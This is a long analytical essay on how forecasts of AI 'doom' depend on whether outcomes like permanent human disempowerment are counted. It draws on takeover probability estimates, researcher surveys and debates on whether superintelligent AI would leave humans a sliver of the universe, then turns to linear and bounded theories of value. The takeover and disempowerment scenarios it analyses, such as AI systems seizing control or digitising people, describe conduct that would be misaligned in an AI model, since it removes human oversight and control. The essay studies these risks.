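Probabilities of "doom" from AI depend on the same choice of scale but don't show which scale was chosen. In 2023, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published separate estimates for several versions of the question.

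| Outcome | Probability | Made up of |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build, 7% from smarter systems that those systems build |
| Most humans die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete | 20% | 11% through takeover, 9% through other causes such as more destructive war |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths from other causes, 15% other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

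Christiano could therefore honestly answer "How likely is doom?" with either 20% or 46%. The 26-point difference, more than half of the 46%, consists of futures he considers irreversibly damaged even though most people survive the first ten years. Future 3 would be among them, because it involves an AI takeover but does not require anyone to die.

Christiano warned that his numbers were good to only "0.5 significant figures" and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another. One reader pointed out that the figure for deaths has a ten-year limit and the takeover figure does not, so the two don't imply that exactly half of takeovers kill most people. Christiano replied that almost all of his takeover probability falls within the ten years. Another reader objected to the third row, arguing that an immortal dictator might rule cruelly for a thousand years and then change his mind, and that such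 a future is neither good nor irreversibly bad.

Christiano expects some humans to survive mainly because AI systems may care about humans a little, whether because of their training, ordinary morality or bargaining. He still thinks a world run by systems that care so little would be bad for people in expectation. He thinks it matters whether the chance of everyone dying is 10%, 50% or 90%, but the answer has little effect on what he works on.

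Forecasters differ widely in what share of doom they expect to be extinction. One commenter on Christiano's estimates contrasted them with those of Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, who put doom at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, which would make extinction at least three-quarters of his doom estimate. The commenter's own figures were 60% for doom and 10% for extinction, which make the share a sixth. These two people would disagree about whether future 3 is likely even if they agreed on whether it is bad.

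The public warnings of September 2026 had the same ambiguity. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. Humans could survive an irreversible loss of control, so Christiano's words cover futures that the headline leaves out. Hubinger's figure covers only extinction, the bottom of the scale, and doesn't indicate which outcomes AI developers would call good if humans survive.

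Other forecasts count only deaths. According to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts in 2026 how likely AI was to cause a disaster that killed at least 10% of the world's population. Someone who was certain of future 3 and expected it to come about peacefully should have answered 0%.

### What survey respondents had to choose from

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine learning researchers about the long-run effects of AI since 2016. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reproduces the options from the 2016 and 2019 surveys. Respondents had to divide 100% probability among five kinds of impact on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g., rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", with three grades in between. Future 3 closely fits the "extremely good" example, since its people flourish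 across a galaxy. No option mentions who controls the future or how much of it humans keep.

Some later questions include more outcomes in the bottom grade. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the latest AI Impacts survey, which was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The mean was 18.3% and the median was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. About a tenth of the invited researchers replied, and the survey probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list.

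The word "similarly" leaves the hardest part of the judgement to the respondent. Someone who thinks a comfortable life without power is nearly as bad as extinction would include future 3 in the estimate, while someone who thinks it is fine would exclude it, so two researchers with the same forecast could give very different answers. A respondent could even put future 3 under "extremely good" in the older question and count it towards the catastrophe in the newer one. The 10% median matches the figure in the Los Angeles Times headline, but the two numbers refer to different events.

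The 2023 results offer a small clue about what respondents had in mind. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a median of 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes, with extinction as the example, and Portfolio gives the same 2023 median for extinction or severe disempowerment. If respondents had expected many futures like future 3 and thought them as bad as extinction, the second median should have been higher. But people tend to round such estimates to 5% or 10%, and one of the questions assumed that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task, so the match isn't strong evidence. In the same survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

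*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey whose lowest option was "Extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Respondents overall assigned 82% of the probability to the other four options, which leaves about 18% for this one. How much of that 18% covers happy people with little power depends on how each respondent defined existential catastrophe, if they had a definition in mind.

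### Comfort, approval and control

Surveys sort possible futures into a few grades, while the physicist Max Tegmark described twelve scenarios in his book *Life 3.0*. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in one line. In two of them, AI systems replace humanity, either as conquerors or as descendants people are proud of. In another, humans destroy themselves before they can build superintelligence. In three more, a surveillance state, a return to simple technology, or an AI "gatekeeper" prevents superintelligence. The "enslaved god" does whatever its human controllers want, whether good or bad, and an "egalitarian utopia" abolishes property and guarantees everyone an income.

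The other four are closest to the case in dispute. In the "libertarian utopia", property rights keep the peace between humans and superintelligences. A "benevolent dictator" enforces strict rules, and most people think this is good. A "protector god" maximises human happiness and hides so well that many people doubt it exists. A "zookeeper" keeps some humans around, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

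The zookeeper and the benevolent dictator both hold power over everyone, and in these summaries they differ mainly in how people feel about it. On a scale of comfort and approval, the dictator is a success and the zookeeper a failure, while on a scale of control both are disempowerment. The protector god is even harder to grade, because its people wrongly feel that they are in control. Innovation Vista, a business consultancy, groups the zookeeper with the other three under peaceful coexistence with "friendly AI". That is one company's reading of the book, but its standard for friendliness is so low that an AI can meet it even when humans lament their fate. None of the twelve summaries specifies how much of the universe anyone holds.

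Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use three measurements instead of a single scale. They describe the state of the world as

(S, C, H)

where S is biological survival, C is the capacity of civilisation to sustain or rebuild itself, and H is meaningful human agency, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. Each measurement has its own disastrous endpoint: extinction, irreversible collapse, or permanent disempowerment. An existential catastrophe has occurred if humanity reaches any one of them, so high marks on two measurements can't make up for the loss of the third. The definition of disempowerment explicitly allows for people who survive and prosper.

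In future 3, S and C are both high. H is low if it measures influence over all of civilisation, and high if it measures how far people run their own galaxy. Sienicki and Sienicki lean towards the first reading, since they define permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, with no realistic way to regain it. They admit that H has no calibrated scale or fixed threshold, and that deciding which kinds of influence matter requires a moral judgement. Their scheme also implies that an estimate of total risk that counts only disasters will leave out gradual disempowerment.

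### The case that a comfortable sliver is a severe loss

Vladimir Nesov, who wrote *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, expects humanity to live comfortably with a small share of the universe, and he regards that as very bad news. In what appears to be his reply to a commenter, he gives about 2% to humanity getting a significant part of the universe, 20% to extinction, and perhaps 1% to futures that warp human life against people's considered wishes. That leaves about 77% for permanent disempowerment. His probability of doom is therefore 20% if doom means only extinction, or about 98% if it means any future in which humanity doesn't get a significant part of the universe. This gap is much wider than Christiano's.

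He worries about the limit on resources, not that life on the sliver would be miserable. A superintelligence could even give people the right amount of challenge, but it could not remove that limit. A given amount of matter can do only so much computing, so individuals who wanted to grow until they matched the strongest AI minds might have to stop short. The limit would also tighten over time, because usable energy will run low everywhere long after the last stars have burned out. A civilisation that started with a tiny reserve would have to shrink or end sooner than one that started with a large reserve.

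Nesov's second complaint is about what humanity gives up for this outcome. By Ord's figures, humanity would lose little by waiting. If AI systems grant people a sliver within ten years, their descendants might have had vastly more by building superintelligence carefully a thousand years later. Nesov thinks the remaining arguments for speed mostly come from putting the health and lifespans of people alive today ahead of humanity's whole future. This disagreement about value helps explain who would call the sliver a success. Someone who is seventy now might value a cure for ageing within ten years more than any number of galaxies a thousand years from now.

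In a separate comment, Nesov observed that people can describe the same outcome, permanent disempowerment, by saying that humanity is "OK" because it survives or that it is "doomed". He thinks this freedom also distorts forecasts. People who want to believe that humanity survives may put too much probability on disempowerment, since it lets them say that everyone lives. People who doubt that AI systems would share the universe may shift probability from the best futures to disempowerment. As an exercise, he suggests assuming that disempowerment won't happen. People who expect humanity to survive must then argue that it gets a large share, and people who doubt that AI would share must argue that it kills everyone.

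*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay Nesov commented on in September 2025, uses the word "fine" in a title that answers the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. There is also an argument for seeing comfortable survival as success. One participant in the discussion of Soares's bins, who wants the distant galaxies used well, conceded that cosmic resources would satisfy an individual's selfish desires almost at once, and that they far exceed what anyone could spend on the welfare of everyone now alive. The remaining question is how to use the surplus, for example to create new people and other minds. If the surplus matters little, future 3 gives humanity everything it needs.

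A commenter on Nesov's essay went further and asked why intelligent life should always need more, when many wisdom traditions recommend balance and detachment from want. The reply was that a minority of AI systems with large appetites would outgrow the modest majority unless something restrained them. That may be a good prediction about who ends up with the galaxies, but it doesn't answer the commenter's question of whether people with one galaxy would be missing anything.

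Nesov recognised a version of this doubt, that freedom from permanent disempowerment might be one spiritual need among many, and that singling out its loss as the great one may give it too much weight. He replies that permanent disempowerment differs from other ills in practice, because a superintelligence could use a trivial share of its resources to fix almost anything else that troubled people, but could lift this limit only by giving up resources that it wants for itself.

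### Whether AI systems would spare anything

Soares and his allies mostly don't dispute that keeping a sliver of the universe's resources would be better than extinction, but they doubt that humans would get it. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* quotes Soares as saying that literally everyone dying is the most likely outcome. The article also cites sceptics such as Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, who complains that nobody can prove or disprove predictions of extinction. Her complaint applies equally to the prediction that a superintelligence would treat people kindly.

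Several commenters on Nesov's essay pressed the point about generosity, and one called permanent comfort on a sliver of the universe's resources a fragile equilibrium. On this view, people would die out, quickly or slowly, if AI systems valued humanity slightly less than the other uses of its resources, and the AI systems would share real power if they valued humanity slightly more. Permanent comfort on a sliver would then require their concern for humans to fall within a narrow range. That range may be wider than the commenter suggests, because AI systems would give up far less by leaving humans a sliver than by leaving them a large share, and many levels of weak concern could be enough for only the sliver. The commenter's argument is stronger if the AI systems have no concern for people at all, since they would then be unwilling to give up even a trivial amount.

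Another objection is that a superintelligence in a hurry might find it most efficient to turn the Earth's living world into computers, and might care more about finishing that soon than about humans surviving in the long run. Nesov agreed that the first years matter. He suggested that the way to preserve people with the fewest resources might be to digitise them, then run or rebuild them when convenient. A superintelligence that wanted to use even fewer could let everyone die and restart humanity later from genetic data and internet archives. He counted this as preserving the future of humanity while killing the people now living, which is probably not what most people who call comfortable survival a success had in mind.

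Commenters also argued about precedent. One pointed to indigenous peoples and to species humans have driven to extinction, and asked why systems trained on human data should do better. Another replied that people do spend something on endangered species and historic objects, and that the same fraction of a superintelligence's resources would be enough to keep humanity going. The first commenter accepted this but said that humans would not get to choose what kind of existence the AI systems preserved, and that it might be a brain scan in storage.

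### How much share, and how much control

People who judge a future by the quality of its lives can be satisfied with very little of the universe. Common-sense utopia fits around one star, and adding galaxies would change their verdict little. Their verdict would change if people existed only as stored scans, or if the AI systems could take back what they had granted whenever another use seemed better. It might also change if people's comfortable lives came with strict enough restrictions. Nesov thinks the AI systems would want to make humanity harmless, perhaps by denying it direct access to the physical world. A person who wants only pleasant experiences could accept that. But common-sense utopia includes the freedom to live beyond Earth, and it isn't clear that people would have this freedom if they could reach other worlds only in simulation.

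Nesov doesn't say how large a share would satisfy him, except that it should be "significant". The half share in future 2 would presumably count. His two reasons for wanting more imply different sizes. The first is his worry about how far individuals can grow. Minds that spread across several stars slow down, because signals take years to travel between them, so even the fastest AI minds would have to fit around one star. A whole galaxy would have room for billions of minds of that size, so future 3 removes much of this worry, provided that the AI systems let individuals grow. His second worry, about how many people can live and for how long, shrinks only as the share increases.

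Nesov assumes that if humanity survives, it will live under some form of superintelligent governance, even if alignment succeeds completely. He objects instead to a permanent ceiling on human development. Sienicki and Sienicki require more human control. They don't require people to supervise everything, but people must be able to challenge decisions, revise objectives and change the arrangements under which AI operates. If a superintelligence gave humans half of the universe and helped them grow without limit, but never let them alter its rules, Nesov could count that as a great success, while by Sienicki and Sienicki's definition it would probably be permanent disempowerment.

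In the reverse case, humanity has one galaxy and real influence over how the other 20 billion are used. It would have high agency despite its tiny share, and Christiano would have no obvious reason to call this a takeover. Its grade on Soares's scale would depend on what people achieved with their influence. If they persuaded the AI systems to use half of the remaining galaxies well, the result would be about as good as future 2.

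Control also comes in degrees. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Vinding points out that "in power" can mean anything from mostly to absolutely in power. A democratic government is mostly in power in its society, and even North Korea's government falls well short of absolute power. If AI systems governed most of the universe as a democratic government governs a country, people might still have courts, votes and a way to recover lost ground. Humanity would then hold its one galaxy as a minority with rights. Under AI systems closer to absolute power, it would hold the same galaxy only for as long as they allowed.

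## How good is a partial share if value grows with resources?

Several calculations so far have assumed that value is proportional to the resources humans hold. The moral theories that support this assumption are called linear views. On these views, the most value a civilisation can achieve grows in proportion to the resources it uses well. The best-known example is total utilitarianism, on which an outcome's value is the sum of all the wellbeing in it, with suffering counted as negative.

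### Why each region adds its own value

Suppose one galaxy supports a trillion happy lives. To a total utilitarian, a second galaxy with another trillion would add as much value as the first, whether the other galaxies were empty or a billion like it already existed. Philosophers call this property separability, which means that each region of space and time contributes to the total independently of what the other regions contain. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that, at large enough scales, only linear views have this property.

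Baker (2024) defends the idea behind separability in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*: the importance of a person's wellbeing does not depend on whether other people exist or how well they live. It would be odd if a child's happiness mattered less because a distant galaxy was full of happy children. Baker quotes the philosopher Bradley Monton, who points out that we can always imagine more orphans who would benefit from a decision, and that the added orphans matter just as much as those already counted.

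Separability is compatible with a second million dollars doing less for a person than the first. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat such diminishing returns as a fact about how useful resources are, which leaves open how much the resulting wellbeing counts. A civilisation that doubles its resources can create new people instead of giving the same people twice as much. Value is still only approximately proportional to resources, since a larger civilisation might, for example, gain from specialisation and trade. But twice as many galaxies should support roughly twice as much of whatever is valuable, because the universe looks much the same everywhere at very large scales.

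Some other theories are linear too. Critical-level views, for example, count only the wellbeing in each life that exceeds some positive level, and subtract any shortfall below it. The sum still grows with the number of galaxies, but the best way to fill a galaxy may change. A total utilitarian might prefer a vast number of beings with modest wellbeing, while a critical-level theorist might prefer fewer beings with better lives.

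### A formula for the share

If regions simply add up, the value of a divided universe is

V = s·h + (1 − s)·a

Here s is the human share, and h and a are the value per unit of resources on the human and AI sides. Both h and a are fractions of what the best possible use would produce, so 1 means the best use, 0 means nothing of value, and a negative number means the resources do more harm than good. The table applies the formula to the six reference futures, assuming that resources outside human hands produce nothing (a = 0) and that humans make the best use of theirs (h = 1) except in future 5.

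| Future | s | V |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Humans use everything nearly as well as possible | 1 | about 1 |
| 2. Humans hold half and use it well | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3. Humans flourish in one galaxy of 20 billion | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 4. Common-sense utopia, with the rest unused | about 10⁻²² | about 10⁻²² |
| 5. Humans use everything badly | 1 | whatever h is |
| 6. AI systems hold everything | 0 | 0 |

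Future 2 is halfway between extinction and the best future, so on a linear view it is equally fair to call it half a success or half a catastrophe. It falls just short of Moorhouse and MacAskill's "mostly-great" category, which starts above 0.5. Humans would need more than half of the universe's resources to reach that category even if they wasted nothing, and if h were below 0.5, they couldn't reach it even with all of them.

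Future 3 is worth almost the same as extinction on this scale. Shifting a one-in-a-billion chance from extinction to future 1 would add twenty times the value of the whole human galaxy. Common-sense utopia is worth far less still. The value of 0.0001 that Moorhouse and MacAskill gave it in their invented example was about a billion billion times too high for a strictly linear view.

Everyone could live well in a future with one of these low scores. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* suggests that even our own world, with all its harm and pain removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that is possible. A total utilitarian can therefore agree that the people in future 3 have wonderful lives, and that it is much better for them to exist than not, but would add that the lives missing from the other galaxies would have mattered just as much.

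Under this formula, moving one percentage point of the universe's resources from AI systems to humans changes V by 0.01 × (h − a), whether humans start with 1% or 98%. If a were equal to h, the size of the human share would make no difference, and if a were greater than h, a larger human share would lower V. The rest of this section keeps a at 0 and does not estimate how high it might be.

### Half a universe used in ordinary ways

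Setting h to 1 assumes that humans fill their part of the universe with the best thing that matter and energy can produce. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that on a linear view, one arrangement of resources is probably the most efficient, and that the best possible future repeats it as many times as possible. The arrangement might be a planet that flourishes for ages, or a brief experience of bliss in a computer the size of a sugar cube. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this hypothetical good "valorium". If pleasure is all that matters, valorium is whatever produces the most pleasure per joule.

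A free and happy civilisation that spanned the universe might make very little valorium. The essay gives the name "extremity of the best" to the claim that the most efficient use of resources produces far more value, per unit, than almost any other likely use. MacAskill and his co-author then make this precise. They start with a probability distribution over how efficiently future civilisations will turn resources into value, based on the evidence available now. From it they make two narrower distributions:

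- D* covers ordinary good uses. It leaves out anything with zero or negative value, and anything at least 90% as efficient as the 99.9th percentile of the original distribution.
- D° covers only the top uses, those at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient use of all.

Extremity of the best is true if the average efficiency in D* is less than a thousandth of the average in D°.

Suppose that it is true, and that humans in future 2 put their half of the universe to average uses from D*. Then h is below 0.001, and

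V < 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005

The human half would be worth less than 0.1% of what it could have been worth, and less than 0.05% of the best use of the whole universe. Devoting 1% of the universe to valorium would produce at least twenty times as much value. Even if the best use were only a hundred times as valuable as ordinary uses, rather than a thousand times, half of the universe used ordinarily would be worth only 0.5% of the best use of the whole.

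But humans would not have to agree on one use. Different groups may hold different parts of space, and *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that individuals may divide their resources between private and moral ends. If a tenth of the human half went to valorium and the rest to ordinary uses, h would rise from 0.001 to about 0.1, and future 2 would be worth about 0.05. That tenth would produce about 99% of the value. On a linear view that accepts extremity of the best, it therefore matters greatly whether some people within the human share are trying to find the best use and are free to pursue it. Why they might fail to do so is a separate question about moral error in human-run futures.

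### Are the best uses really a thousand times better?

*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that extremity of the best depends on how people are likely to use resources, not on all the ways matter could be arranged. It therefore doesn't follow from the fact that nearly all possible arrangements are worthless and the best is far better than nearly all the others. Almost no possible arrangement of matter is a working car, but General Motors is still likely to make one.

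It is also not enough to show that value has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme cases are much more common than on a bell curve. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all have such distributions, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think that value per unit of resources probably does too. But the best uses in a heavy-tailed distribution could be fifty times better than ordinary ones, which is far short of a thousand. Physics also limits the tail, because a given amount of matter and energy can do only a limited amount of computing.

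Most of the direct evidence concerns human pleasure and pain, so it bears most clearly on hedonism, the view that wellbeing consists of good and bad experiences. Some people report experiences that seem far better than ordinary ones. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky, who had epilepsy, said that a few seconds of the bliss it sometimes brought him were worth ten years of life. Taken literally, his claim would make those seconds tens of millions of times better than ordinary ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that both writers were exaggerating and would not have made the trade.

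Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, tried to measure such differences. They asked 97 adults to compare the intensity of their two most pleasurable experiences, and of their two most painful ones. Over half said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. That gap is indirect evidence of a wide overall range. If someone draws a handful of experiences from a narrow scale, the top two will usually be close together, whereas a very wide scale leaves more room between them. Seven doublings cover a range of more than a hundred to one. In simulations, heavy-tailed distributions also fitted the answers better than a narrow range of intensity.

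Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call this support tentative, and it supports extremity of the best even less. The sample was small, and people may say "twice as intense" without having a real ratio in mind. The hypothesis is also about the gap between the mildest and most intense human experiences, which Gómez-Emilsson and Percy put at a hundredfold or more, whereas extremity of the best requires the top uses of resources to be a thousand times better than the *average* good use.

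Research on perception provides some evidence on the other side. According to Weber-Fechner laws, the strength of a sensation grows with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling adds about the same amount of sensation. A sound with a thousand times the intensity is only about ten such steps louder. Perceptions of light and weight roughly follow the same pattern, and *Beyond Existential Risk* cites some indication that pleasant feelings do too. If so, adding more of what causes pleasure would soon produce little extra pleasure. However, such a law might hold within one kind of experience but not between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but holding even one may be vastly better than eating ice cream.

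People's choices also count against a thousandfold difference. In informal polls by MacAskill and his co-author, people generally refused a 50% risk of death in exchange for a 50% chance of an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. They may have refused simply because they did not want to die, so the essay offers a choice that doesn't involve death. One option is a guaranteed ten years as good as the best experiences you have ever had. The other is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years that are neutral overall. The gamble would have the higher expected value if the best possible experience were more than a thousand times better than your best so far, but most people would probably take the guarantee.

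The other choice, which involves no risk, is between the same guaranteed ten years and three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is a little less than a thousandth of ten years, so the numbers are almost the same as before, but a dislike of gambling can no longer explain why someone prefers the first option. The essay concludes that the first option seems better, or that it is at least unclear which is better.

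These intuitions come from human experience, which may be a poor guide to what is possible. An accident can destroy a person's chance of having children within minutes, but nothing could improve it as much so quickly. Selection for terrible pain was therefore stronger than selection for equally extreme joy. Minds designed for happiness might feel joy as intense as our worst agony, and we might be unable to imagine that joy well enough to choose sensibly.

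It is even harder to judge extremity of the best on other theories of wellbeing. If wellbeing is getting what you want, we would need to know whether a being with enormously strong desires gains more than we do from having them satisfied. If wellbeing includes the appreciation of beauty, we would need to know whether the deepest possible appreciation is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset. *Beyond Existential Risk* is agnostic about extremity of the best. MacAskill was more inclined towards a similar idea a few months earlier, when he and Moorhouse wrote that value per unit of resources was likely to have a fat-tailed distribution.

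Agnosticism leaves a wide range of estimates for future 2, and they are difficult to average because the result depends on which value is held fixed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the best uses are 10 times as good as ordinary ones and a 10% chance that they are 1,000 times as good. If the best use is worth 1 in both cases, an ordinary use is worth 0.09 on average, and the human half is worth about 0.045 of the best future. If the ordinary use is worth 1 in both cases instead, the best use is worth 109 on average, and the human half is worth about 0.005 of the best future.

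The second method gives great weight to extreme possibilities. If we move one percentage point of that 10% to the possibility that the best uses are 100,000 times as good, the average value of the best use rises from 109 to about 1,100. *Beyond Existential Risk* objects that this process has no natural end. Someone who takes the thousandfold gap seriously must also give some non-negligible probability to a gap of 100,000, or ten billion, and the average may grow without limit. The essay takes this as a sign that the method gives too much influence to unlikely claims about enormous value.

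### A tiny chance of everything

Linear views face a similar problem even when nobody doubts which theory of value is right. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guarantee of common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. On a linear view, the gamble has an expected value of about 10⁻⁵, while the guarantee is worth 10⁻²², so the gamble is better by a factor of about 10¹⁷. Nearly everyone finds this hard to believe. *Beyond Existential Risk* reports that, by its authors' own common-sense intuitions, no future is good enough to justify even a gamble with a 0.1% chance of success.

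The objection applies equally to future 3, where a guaranteed human galaxy is worth 5 × 10⁻¹¹ and the same gamble is worth 200,000 times as much. It does not apply to future 2, because a guaranteed half of the universe, used well, is worth more than any gamble with less than a 50% chance of the whole. Even if humans use their half in ordinary ways, it is worth 0.0005, which is 50 times as much as the 0.001% gamble. This objection to linear views is therefore more useful to the people most likely to call a small human share a success than to those defending a half share.

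Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, or recklessness. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that it is hard to avoid. In their example, a dying person has a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and then offers more swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade seems worthwhile. After 50,000 trades, the person dies that night, holding a ticket that had less than one chance in 10²¹ of giving them 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

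Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of uncertain prospects must be at least one of three unwelcome things: reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a reckless theory, it is better to give up any sure benefit for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough one. Under a timid theory, it is sometimes better to pass up a gain of any size than to accept a slight drop in probability. Under a non-transitive theory, each trade in a series can be an improvement even though the last prospect is no better than the first. Total utilitarianism combined with expected value is reckless about creating good lives. The finite size of the reachable universe limits the stakes in practice, but the limit is so high that, on this view, a one in 10²¹ chance of the best future would still beat common-sense utopia.

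### Ways to avoid the gamble

A linear view only ranks outcomes, so someone who holds it can still think that nobody has the right to take the gamble. This makes the view much easier to accept, but it doesn't change the ranking of futures. If a natural event offered the same odds without anyone having to choose, they would still have to hope for the gamble. They would also still have to say that future 3 loses nearly everything.

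Another way out is to let value grow in proportion to resources but be cautious about risk. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory, a cautious person gives good outcomes less weight than their probability. Baker illustrates this with Buchak's example r(p) = p², which gives a probability of 0.5 a weight of only 0.25 and a 0.001% chance a weight of 10⁻¹⁰. That weight would have to be a trillion times smaller to make common-sense utopia the better option, and even at 10⁻¹⁰ the gamble is twice as good as future 3.

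With more extreme caution, such as r(p) = p⁵, the weight falls to 10⁻²⁵ and common-sense utopia becomes the better option. But the same rule would make a guaranteed half of the universe better than an 87% chance of all of it, which many people would think too cautious. Beckstead and Thomas add that no fixed rule of this kind can prevent recklessness in general. As long as every positive probability gets some positive weight and value has no upper limit, a large enough prize, however unlikely, will outweigh any guarantee.

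It might be better to ignore very small probabilities, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed in 1714. But almost any outcome becomes very improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Ten happy years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny chance, and it would be absurd to ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of a prospect, except to break ties.

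Baker lists objections that he thinks also apply to the repaired rule. For instance, a lottery that almost certainly pays a penny but carries a tiny risk of doom would count as a sure gain of a penny. Discounting also does little when the odds are slightly better. Someone with a linear view who ignored chances below 0.01% would refuse the 0.001% gamble but could still prefer a 0.02% chance of the best future to common-sense utopia. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* responds to the devil's offers by applying the threshold to each small change in probability too. That can help only if the rule also tracks the total change, since 50,000 negligible losses add up to almost certain death.

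*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), a blog post, offers a simpler response: people managed without formal decision theory for most of history, and if it leads to paradox when values are huge, they can set it aside without being irrational. This is an appealing answer to the devil, but it also removes the basis for rating the reference futures on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, which gets its numbers from the same kind of gamble. Without those gambles, a total utilitarian could still say that future 3 contains one 20-billionth of the possible wellbeing, but would need another reason to conclude that it is almost as bad as extinction.

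People who want to avoid the gamble but keep the scale can replace a linear view of value with a bounded one, which denies that value keeps growing with resources.

### Accepting the gamble

Some people may decide that the gamble is better, strange as that seems. The case for it rests largely on what the alternatives imply. Beckstead and Thomas consider a machine that has a 10% chance of being switched on, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. A new design saves 10,000 lives if switched on, but 1% of the time it fails and saves only 999. That seems clearly better. The next design saves 100,000 lives but only 998 when it fails, and so on. After a thousand such improvements, the machine saves an astronomical number of lives when it works and none when it fails. A timid person who prefers the first design to the last has to reject one of these improvements or give up transitivity.

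Timid theories also clash with separability. They imply that who lives in galaxies nobody here can affect can determine whether a small increase in the chance of creating some lives is worth more than a large chance of creating vastly more. Beckstead and Thomas find this very hard to accept. If we could greatly improve the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty, it would be absurd to call this trivial because wonderful things had happened in distant galaxies long ago. Someone who adopted a linear view because they think each life counts for itself may therefore find it easier to accept the gamble than to give up that idea.

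But recklessness also threatens the share formula. Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, above every guaranteed finite one. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that a classical utilitarian might then aim to maximise the probability of infinite value instead of the finite value within reach. In that case, whether humans held one galaxy or ten billion would matter mainly for how it changed the chance of infinite value.

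## Does a limit on value make a partial share good enough?

Common-sense utopia seems worth more than one part in 10²² of the value of the best possible future. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of *No Easy Eutopia*, compares it with a gamble that has a 10% chance of the best possible future and otherwise leads to extinction within a few hundred years. Intuitively, its authors strongly prefer the guaranteed utopia. On the scale built from gambles, that preference puts common-sense utopia above 0.1, and anyone who would also turn down the gamble at a 50% chance must put it above 0.5.

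Bounded views allow such scores. They can still start from the sum of everyone's wellbeing, but a function f then turns that sum into value:

V = f(total wellbeing)

More wellbeing is always better, but f is concave, which means that each addition raises V by less than the one before, and V never passes a fixed cap. One simple function of this kind is

f(x) = x / (x + k)

Here x is the amount of resources that people use well, the cap is 1, and k is the amount needed to reach half the cap. If k is one star system, common-sense utopia is worth 0.5. Two star systems used equally well are worth 0.67, and ten are worth 0.91.

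### How low the cap has to be

The value of a partial share depends on k. The table below assumes that AI systems produce nothing good or bad with their part of the universe. It rescales the values so that the best use of the whole reachable universe is worth 1.

| Amount that gets halfway to the cap | Future 4 (one star system) | Future 3 (one galaxy) | Future 2 (half of the universe) |
|---|---|---|---|
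| One star system | 0.5 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| One galaxy | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 0.5 | almost 1 |
| A tenth of the reachable universe | 10⁻²¹ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.92 |
| The whole reachable universe | 2 × 10⁻²² | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.67 |
| No cap (linear view) | 10⁻²² | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.5 |

If one star system is enough to reach half the cap on value, half of the universe is worth only about one part in 10²² less than the whole. As the cap rises, the results approach those of a linear view, on which half of the universe is worth half as much as the whole.

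How well humans use their share also matters much less if the cap is low. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that on a bounded view, scale can make up for inefficiency. Suppose that humans in future 2 achieve only a thousandth of what their resources could produce. On a linear view, their half is then worth 0.0005. If one well-used star system is enough to reach half the cap, their half is still worth almost 1, because a thousandth of 5 × 10²¹ star systems is 5 × 10¹⁸, far more than it takes to get close to the cap.

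However, the cap can't be too low. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that if the world were already close to it, the future could add little value, so there would be little reason to prevent extinction for the sake of the long-run future.

### A cap on the value of the whole universe

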